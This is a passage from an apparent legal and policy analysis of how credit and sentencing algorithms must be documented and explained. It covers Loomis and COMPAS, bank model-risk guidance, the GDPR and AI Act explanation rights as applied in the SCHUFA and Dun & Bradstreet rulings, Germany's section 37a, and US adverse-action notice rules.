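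The report warned that the scores should not decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in confinement and five under supervision, according to the state's brief to the US Supreme Court on SCOTUSblog (2017).

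Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. An expert testified for him that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the court did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe treated the tool's weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his scores, that they rested on group data instead of his own case, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account.

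In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It answered the objection about secrecy by pointing out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the scores wrong. Checking the answers protects a defendant against a false entry, but it doesn't show how much the 12 arrests affected the scores. The loan applicant would be in the same position if they knew the figure of 60% but not the weight of −0.05. The court accepted the use of group data as long as judges also weighed other factors. It accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so leaving gender out would make the scores less accurate for both.

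The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with COMPAS scores must state the limits on their use and include five cautions:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
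- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
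- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison them. In Loomis's case, the judge decided both questions by ruling out probation.

All the justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". At the hearing, neither side's lawyers could answer many questions about how the tool worked, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case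 in 2017.

### Whether written warnings change decisions

The Loomis case is discouraging because the judge cited the COMPAS scores despite a warning that they were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the scores had received "little or no weight". That may be true, but nobody can test it, and a judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to say so.

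Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the court's warnings in an experiment published in 2021. They showed 50 past cases, with the machine's predictions, to 878 Americans with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. The warnings also didn't make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The result may not carry over completely to judges at sentencing, but it is still better evidence than the court's expectation that cautions would help judges decide how much weight to give the scores.

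One likely reason is that the cautions don't quantify the error. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate the risk posed by minority offenders can't tell whether a score of 8 should be a 7 or a 4, or whether this defendant's score is affected at all. The 80% figure in the invented model card is more useful because a loan officer can calculate a correction from it.

An organisation can also measure whether its staff heed a documented caution. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool did not take into account. If a lender expected a similar rate and its officers overruled only 20 of 10,000 scores, the lender would have good reason to doubt that they were considering the model's limits.

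### How bank supervisors use documentation

Bank supervisors expect banks to test a model against its stated purpose and limits. In the United States, the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

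Under the new guidance, development generally starts with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. Validation usually comes before first use and has three parts. Reviewers assess whether the design and assumptions make sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it still works as customers and markets change. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis and controls, because even a sound model becomes risky when misapplied. The same principles apply to models from vendors, although a vendor may withhold its code and data.

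Before using the loan formula for car loans, the lender would have to check its predictions against actual repayments again. The lender could then cite that evidence when applicants asked why they should trust the score.

The new guidance is less demanding about documentation, with only two sentences on how it supports continuity and helps banks fix problems. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

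The agencies also define model risk by its potential for adverse financial consequences. When a lender refuses a borrower who would have repaid, it loses only the profit on one loan, while the borrower may go without a car or lose a job that depends on having one. A bank can therefore manage its model risk well and still have little to tell the people it refuses.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found this gap in model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their paper, *Managing explanations*, was written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, and used the US guidance then in force. The guidelines generally require banks to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations and to have independent staff validate it. None explicitly covers what a firm owes to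 customers affected by the output.

Regulators differ on models that a bank buys. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to use the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The stricter rule would have large effects elsewhere. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

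Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one, and that documentation should show how the bank has dealt with explainability in high-impact uses. They would also let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly better and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. This trade-off is reasonable for a bank's own risks, but it would be bad for refused applicants unless the bank still had to give each of them an accurate reason.

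### How complete the documents are

Developers often leave a model's limits out of its model card. In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers most often completed the section on training, and least often those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A blank limitations section could mean that the developer looked for problems and found none, or that nobody looked. As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that developers who cannot determine a risk should write that they considered it and that it remains unknown.

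Even well-known AI companies leave much undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 disclosure items. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

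The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions a change in the criteria, which may account for some of the latest fall. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies usually publish test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A deployer therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, and their customers may ask for more documentation. If so, a lender that makes documentation a condition of purchase has some chance of getting it.

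### General-purpose models

A developer can state the intended use of a credit score in one sentence, but a language model that drafts poems, writes software and summarises credit bureau files has too many uses for that, and its developer has probably not tested it on bureau files. US bank supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 model risk guidance because it is new and changing quickly, but they still expect banks to govern it. They plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

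Article 25 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the developer's documentation duties. That company knows how the system will be used, but it often knows the least about how the model was developed.

The lender can still document its own use. It could state that the model may extract balances, credit limits and update dates from bureau files but may not recommend a decision, then test the model on 500 files with known contents. If the model left out the update date in 10 files, the error rate would be 2%, or about 2,000 errors in 100,000 applications. The lender could record that rate, and a reviewer would learn more about the refused loan from it than from the model's score on a science exam.

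### Getting limits to the person who decides

The officer took about a minute to confirm the refusal. A 45-day limit in the technical file would not have helped, because that file goes to authorities, and the instructions for use may reach only the lender's IT department. Wisconsin's court took a better approach by requiring the cautions to appear in the same report as the scores. But given the results of the bail experiment, the lender should not expect much from printing the limit beside the score. Having the software withhold the score until someone enters a newer balance would work better.

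That would also make it harder to use a disclaimer to shift blame. A developer that writes "for decision support only" can blame the deployer for relying on the score, and the deployer can blame the officer, who had no time to do anything but rely on it. Developers may even profit from a use they disclaim. After the Loomis ruling, the vendor, Equivant, published a statement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, and announced in its headline that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. However, one of the court's five cautions was that the company had not developed COMPAS for sentencing.

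In Europe, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the developer's instructions, sales materials and public statements, so a developer that advertised a tool to judges could not easily rely on a line in the manual that excluded sentencing. For a limit within the intended use, such as one on the age of a card balance, a regulator could ask whether the developer gave deployers the means to comply with it. If the lender's screen showed a utilisation of 60% but not the date of the underlying balances, the officer could not have followed the instruction.

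## The right to an explanation in Europe

Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a lender that uses an automated system to refuse a loan must give the applicant certain information. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

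Article 15 lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), an organisation that makes automated decisions of this kind must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation, but recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

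### The dispute over what the GDPR promised

In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied the next year that no such right existed. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the recital. They also argued that "the logic involved" meant how a system works in general, which an organisation can describe before it has decided anything. On that reading, the lender could tell every applicant that it considers income, credit utilisation and credit history, without saying how these affected any particular application.

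Selbst and Powles replied, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and that it must at least help people exercise their other GDPR rights. An applicant who knows only the names of three inputs can say little when contesting a refusal. Their argument was stronger, but for several years regulators could reasonably choose either reading.

### When a score is itself a decision

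In July 2018 someone applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, a German bank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. The applicant had no record of payment problems. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described the types of data it generally uses but kept its calculation secret. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse accepted that answer in 2020, and the applicant sued the commissioner in Wiesbaden, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

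The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA, since the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the CJEU held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that it could. *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a later judgment by the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, restates the rule. A credit bureau's automated score of a person's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person.

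The CJEU wanted to close a gap. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau would not have had to explain it because it had not formally made the decision. After the ruling, the bureau must explain the score, and it needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores lawfully.

A lender that calculates its own scores can still argue that a human made the decision. In the hypothetical loan, an officer confirmed the refusal about a minute after opening the file. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, that confirmation is unlikely to make the decision a human one if the officer nearly always follows the score. But if officers actually examine the files and often overrule the score, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the duty to explain under Article 15(1)(h).

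### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled the dispute over explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit.

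An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the bureau had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least not justified withholding the information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the bureau had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

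In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must concisely and intelligibly explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The court reasoned from the article's purpose that people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they first understand the reasons for it.

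Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. An organisation may still publish a simple formula. SCHUFA's 2026 points table, for example, gives the complete calculation, and most people can add up the points.

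The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not use the term. For example, the lender could tell the refused applicant that it would have approved the application if utilisation had been 20% instead of 60%. However, the CJEU said only that a judge "could" find such a statement sufficient, and the statement would not have revealed that the bureau's file still contained a closed card.

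To find an error of that kind, the applicant would rely on another part of Article 15, its opening sentence, which guarantees access to the data themselves. The court pointed out that people can use this access to check whether the data are correct. If the credit profile the bureau sent CK was not the one behind the phone company's refusal, she could demand the real one under the same sentence. The bureau would then have to explain why the two results differed.

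The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a slightly broader right than the judgment does. According to the press release, people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how it used them, whereas the corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data. The press release is not binding, but a list of data alone would hardly describe a procedure anyway.

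The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to the procedure the organisation used. An organisation that explains a complex model through an approximation such as LIME takes a legal risk, because the approximation describes a different procedure. But the recipient can seldom test whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court worried that a bureau could send a false account without anyone noticing. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped to check the account, but it contained those people's data, and the bureau also claimed trade secrets.

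### Trade secrets go to a judge

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that member states may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see.

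For the refused loan, a judge could let the lender keep its exact weights secret but order it to reveal that utilisation counted most and that utilisation of 20% would have been enough. The judge could also run the formula on the applicant's data and check that it gives −1. This is a considerable improvement on Houston, where SAS withheld its calculations even from the school district that paid for them. But the applicant must still bring a case and trust an inspection they cannot see, and the judge may need to hire an expert, as the Vienna court did.

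The procedure also exposes weak claims of secrecy. In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against a credit agency that had invoked trade secrets without specifying them and never submitted the material, despite the court's repeated requests. The agency had also denied making automated decisions, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, both indicating "very good creditworthiness". The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, as PPC Land reported.

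### What German courts ordered SCHUFA to explain

Two months after the CJEU's judgment, the Bayreuth court turned the suggestion about changed data into a specific order. Many banks had refused a woman consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, mostly without giving reasons. The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score it had sent these banks and to state, for each item, what the score would have been without it.

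A notice in this form is more useful than one that names the most influential factor. In the hypothetical loan example, it would have shown the applicant that their score would have passed the threshold without the card they had already closed.

If either of two items, such as two unpaid debts, is enough to ruin the score, removing one item at a time can still hide their influence. The court anticipated this and told SCHUFA to group similar items that have no effect individually, then report the score without the whole group. This does not cover items of different kinds, such as an unpaid debt and a recent house move.

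The Bayreuth court also awarded the woman €3,000 for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted against her. It did not compensate her for the refused loans, because it acknowledged that the banks might well have turned her down even if SCHUFA had followed the rules.

The Wiesbaden case returned from Luxembourg and ended in November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan. According to PPC Land, the court there held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence on the 85.96% score, and explain how changing them would alter the score. SCHUFA must also explain why these data predict repayment, whether the applicant's neighbourhood played a part, and why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas, coefficients and comparison groups secret.

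The duty to say why the data predict repayment requires part of a justification as well as an account of the calculation, but it does not cover TeamBank's reasons for refusing people with that score. Explaining the risk class matters because a percentage means little without a comparison. The invented lender, whose threshold is 73%, would approve someone with an 86% chance of repaying.

TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of several things it considered. The court rejected this argument because the bank had commissioned a special scoring model for this type of loan and consulted it for every application. The ruling requires Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA but lets the commissioner choose the measures. Other German states have their own data protection authorities. The court allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

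The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dealt with the same right in October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant who had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA sent out about him in 12 months. For enquiries by a single bank, the estimated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference. A higher court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to give him some of the details he wanted. The Federal Court overturned the Dresden rulings and sent four such cases back for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

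Commentators disagree about who won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, calls the outcome a victory for the data collectors and stresses that people can demand details only if a company relied decisively on the score. Pfitzer, a lawyer, emphasises that the court made such reliance much easier to prove, because a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score is enough. The two accounts are compatible, since SCHUFA escaped the orders for now but the people who sued it have a better chance in the new hearings.

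The burden of proof matters because applicants cannot see how a bank uses their scores. SCHUFA argued before the court in Bayreuth that the woman must show how each bank had used her score, and that its contracts forbade customers to process scores automatically. The court presumed that companies that pay for scores rely on them, and thought it highly unusual for anyone to review a small loan individually after a bad score. Without this presumption, people would need an explanation from the bank before they could demand one from the bureau.

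### Austria separates the person from the statistics

On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited another way to get information about a credit score. A man wanted to see the statistical values a credit bureau had used to calculate his score. A lower court ordered the bureau to disclose them, reasoning that they were his personal data because the bureau had selected them by his age and place of residence. The supreme court set that order aside. It held that a score is personal data even if inaccurate, but that general economic statistics do not become personal data just because a bureau uses them to calculate someone's score, according to PPC Land.

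Suppose the lender's formula also included the unemployment rate in the applicant's town. The applicant could demand their utilisation of 60% and score of −1 under the opening sentence of Article 15(1), because both would be personal data. The unemployment rate is the same for everyone in town, so the applicant could not demand it as personal data.

The applicant might still be able to demand it as part of an explanation. The court expressly left open whether the bureau must disclose such values under Article 15(1)(h), a question at issue in parallel proceedings. The CJEU's test suggests that the bureau must at least mention them if they matter to the score, since someone whose score fell because of their town's unemployment rate cannot understand the procedure without knowing that the rate was used.

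### Germany's new scoring law

After the *SCHUFA* ruling, it was unclear whether German law still authorised credit scoring. The CJEU had left national courts to decide whether section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act was compatible with EU law, and the Bayreuth court decided that it was not. The Bundestag passed a replacement, section 37a, on 17 April 2026 as part of a consumer credit law. The Bundestag followed its legal affairs committee's recommendations, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The committee's text and reasons appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026) published the act on 18 May, and section 37a has applied since 20 November 2026.

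Under certain conditions, Section 37a permits automated scores for decisions about contracts and credit bureaus' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. The scores may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, or a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data, or payments into and out of bank accounts. The section also forbids scoring minors. A recognised statistical method must show that the remaining data are relevant to the behaviour the score predicts. A bureau may count an unpaid debt only under listed conditions, for example if a court has confirmed it, or if the person has not disputed it after two written reminders and a warning that a bureau might take it into account.

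Anyone who has been scored can ask for an explanation. The statute's requirements overlap with what the two courts ordered, but the three differ on several points.

| What SCHUFA must tell someone | Bayreuth, April 2025 | Wiesbaden, November 2025 | Section 37a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Every item behind each score | The data actually used | The data and criteria used |
| Influence of the data | The score without each item | Factors ranked by influence, and the effect of changes | The weighting of the most influential criteria and categories |
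| What the score means | Nothing further | Why 85.96% counted as high risk | How informative the score is |
| Why the data predict repayment | Not ordered | Yes | Not listed |

The Bayreuth judge had said that "a probability value is a probability value" and that interpreting it was up to the banks. Section 37a reflects the opposite view. The committee suggests that a bureau could state a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who don't, and should compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population. The comparison would help most people. A Gini coefficient describes the whole model, so it would not help the refused applicant understand their own score.

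Credit bureaus must keep the information needed for an explanation for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum for logs. Companies told the government that they had sometimes deleted such data much sooner. The section also gives people the right to contest a decision, state their view and have a human decide. These rights apply against whoever made the decision, so someone refused by a bank because of a SCHUFA score may have to complain to both the bank and SCHUFA.

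The government expects about 20,000 challenges a year, assuming that people make 8 million requests for their data, that 5% of them receive a result that is not fully positive, and that 5% of those people object. It allows 15 minutes for each case, including collecting the data and writing a reply. That may be enough time to confirm a score, but hardly enough to discover that a card company never reported a closed account. The committee calls its figure a very rough estimate, and it would be too low if the new explanations gave more people grounds to object.

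The ban on address data caused the most disagreement. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected in February that a ban without exceptions on address and account data would endanger established methods of preventing fraud. In its reasons, the committee answers part of this objection by stating that the ban covers only the calculation of scores and that online shops may still check addresses automatically to detect fraud. It defends the ban by citing the risk of discrimination. The old law had prohibited only scores based exclusively on addresses, a restriction that was easy to get around.

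It is less clear what counts as address data. Huertas reports that SCHUFA's new score, in use since March 2026, gives up to 94 points for time at the current address. A bureau can calculate that time only from a record of addresses, but the result does not show whether someone lives in a rich or a poor district, which is the information that most obviously risks discrimination. Before section 37a was enacted, the Bayreuth court doubted that the number of someone's previous addresses was address data. It also accepted SCHUFA's undisputed statement that people who move often are harder for creditors to reach and more likely to miss payments. Section 37a does not define address data, so a court may have to decide whether awarding points for time at an address is lawful.

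The opposition party AfD also objected that the GDPR's exception for explicit consent remains available. Lenders could ask applicants to consent to a score that uses the forbidden data, and people who want better terms would agree. This may work only if someone who needs a loan can consent freely. The objection is a reason to watch how lenders word their forms, but the duty to explain is still just as useful.

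### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies whether or not a decision is fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

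For the refused loan, the lender would have to say that software calculated a score, that an officer confirmed the result, and that the score fell below the threshold mainly because of high utilisation. It would have to say this even if it could show that its officers think carefully about every file. Article 86 therefore matters most to people whose cases a human really decided with the help of a score, such as job applicants whom a recruiter rejects after reading a ranking.

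Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment, education and public benefits. It excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. EU or national law may restrict the right. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR instead.

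The lender's formula may not count as an AI system under the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition. If the lender's weighted sum fell outside it, the applicant would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, but the GDPR would still apply because it covers every kind of automated processing. It would be odd to exempt the simplest models from a duty to explain, since they are the easiest to explain.

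The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes it less clear when the right begins to apply. It postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. The Commission's draft delayed the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of developers and deployers. Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 unless the legislators delayed it separately.

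Even then, the right may have no practical effect yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in the first of the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to delay the right, and that the list in Annex III is already public. The lender's argument fits the structure of the Act better, because a right that depends on a classification can hardly apply before the classification does. Until a court decides, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

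### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, separately from its amendment to the AI Act. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The draft would replace that right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions, and the three exceptions would become the conditions. A lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

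The Commission argues that the present wording leaves companies uncertain. A human could assess almost any loan application, so automation is almost never necessary on a strict reading, and an online lender that approves small loans in seconds may be breaking the law. The draft would remove that doubt and keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Applicants seem to gain little from a rule that makes a lender employ someone to confirm one score a minute.

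Critics reply that the word "necessary" would lose most of its meaning, since a lender could then automate any refusal it found convenient to automate, with human review only after a complaint. The German government itself assumes that 19 out of 20 people who receive a result that is not fully positive do not object, so this safeguard would rarely protect them. The objection is strong for decisions about housing or work, but weaker for small loans that applicants can easily seek elsewhere, unless every lender uses the same score.

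The Dutch government warned that some changes in the wider package go beyond simplification, and the EU's data protection authorities objected to its narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. The package was still a contested proposal when PPC Land reported on the Austrian judgment of June 2026.

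The proposed Article 22 would not abolish the right that CK won, because Article 15(1)(h) would still require organisations to explain their automated decisions. The narrower definition would not help lenders much, since they know their applicants' names. A less prominent change that could matter more would let organisations refuse requests for data, or charge for them, if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this against an applicant who asks for their file in order to sue over a refused loan, even though the applicant may have no other way to find out about the closed card.

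## Notices of reasons in American law

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lenders do have a detailed duty to explain refusals of credit, whether or not software took part, and some states are now adding rules for other high-impact decisions. A lender that refuses credit must send a notice without being asked, but a few short phrases such as "length of employment" can satisfy its duty to explain. In Europe, an applicant usually has to ask the lender for an explanation and may need a court to settle how much it must contain.

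### The duty to state reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976. Having to state a reason makes it harder for a lender to hide discrimination, and an applicant who knows the reason can correct a mistake or reapply with better prospects.

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a notice of refusal must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Under the regulation, as quoted on BankersOnline, it is not enough for a lender to cite its internal standards or policies, or to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.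 The refused applicant's score of −1 against a threshold of 1 would therefore not count as a reason.

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a score must disclose every principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if applicants cannot see what it has to do with repayment. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

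The reasons also have to come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the lender must choose its reasons from the scored inputs. If an automatic rule blocked the loan, the lender must name the factor in that rule, so a lender with a hidden rule about postcodes could not cite credit utilisation instead. If the score was borderline and an officer refused the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from both stages.

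These rules set a strict standard of faithfulness but require very little detail. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, and it need not justify considering residence.

### Key factors behind a credit score

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers information that lenders get from credit bureaus. A lender that refuses someone because of a bureau's report must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them.

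Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender cannot substitute the key factors behind a credit score for the principal reasons for its decision, or the reverse. For example, a lender might find an applicant's bureau score acceptable but refuse the loan because of low income. If the key factors were card balances and a late payment, an applicant who saw only those could pay off a card and be no closer to getting the loan.

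For the applicant with the closed card, the two statutes work well together. "Credit utilisation" on the notice would point to the card entries, and the free report would show that the bureau still listed the card as open. If the applicant disputed the entry, the bureau would generally have 30 days to investigate. But neither statute obliges the lender to reconsider its refusal, so the applicant might have to apply again.

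These rights depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. A lender that buys a rent record from a bureau must disclose that it used a report. If it finds the same late payment in bank statements the applicant supplied, it need only give the reason. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

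### Turning a score into a short list

The commentary allows a lender to rank the reasons in two ways. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods give different rankings for the refused loan, as the baselines did earlier, so the lender could lawfully list either credit history or utilisation first. It may also use another method if the results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved one, which is a loose test when the approved methods give different results.

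Both methods suit a points table, where each factor has its own score. A complex model has no separate points, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, typically with feature attributions, and then put the result into words. Appendix C of the regulation (CustomsMobile, *Appendix C to Part 1002*) contains ten sample forms. The first has a checklist of about two dozen reasons, including "limited credit experience", "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "bankruptcy".

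The checklist has no box for credit utilisation. The closest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which compares debt with income rather than with the credit limit. Someone who earns €30,000 and owes €1,200 on a card with a €2,000 limit has a utilisation of 60%, but the debt is only 4% of their income. If the lender ticked that box, the applicant would believe they owed too much for their salary, when a higher card limit might have been enough for approval. The appendix warns lenders against ticking the nearest reason and expects them to add their own if none fits. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the listed "insufficient credit references".

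When a model has many inputs, a notice can also list accurate reasons but give a poor idea of why the applicant failed. Suppose an applicant falls 2 points short under a model with 200 inputs. A recent enquiry accounts for 0.3 of the shortfall, ten measures of card debt account for 0.1 each, and smaller amounts make up the remaining 0.7. If the lender ranks each input separately, the enquiry comes first and the top four inputs account for only 0.6 of the 2 points, so the applicant could put all four right and still be refused. Grouping the ten measures as "card debt" would put that reason first, with 1.0.

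The duty can still discourage bad practice before any notice goes out. A lender whose model penalises people for applying at three in the morning would have to list "time of application" as a reason, and may prefer to remove that input.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

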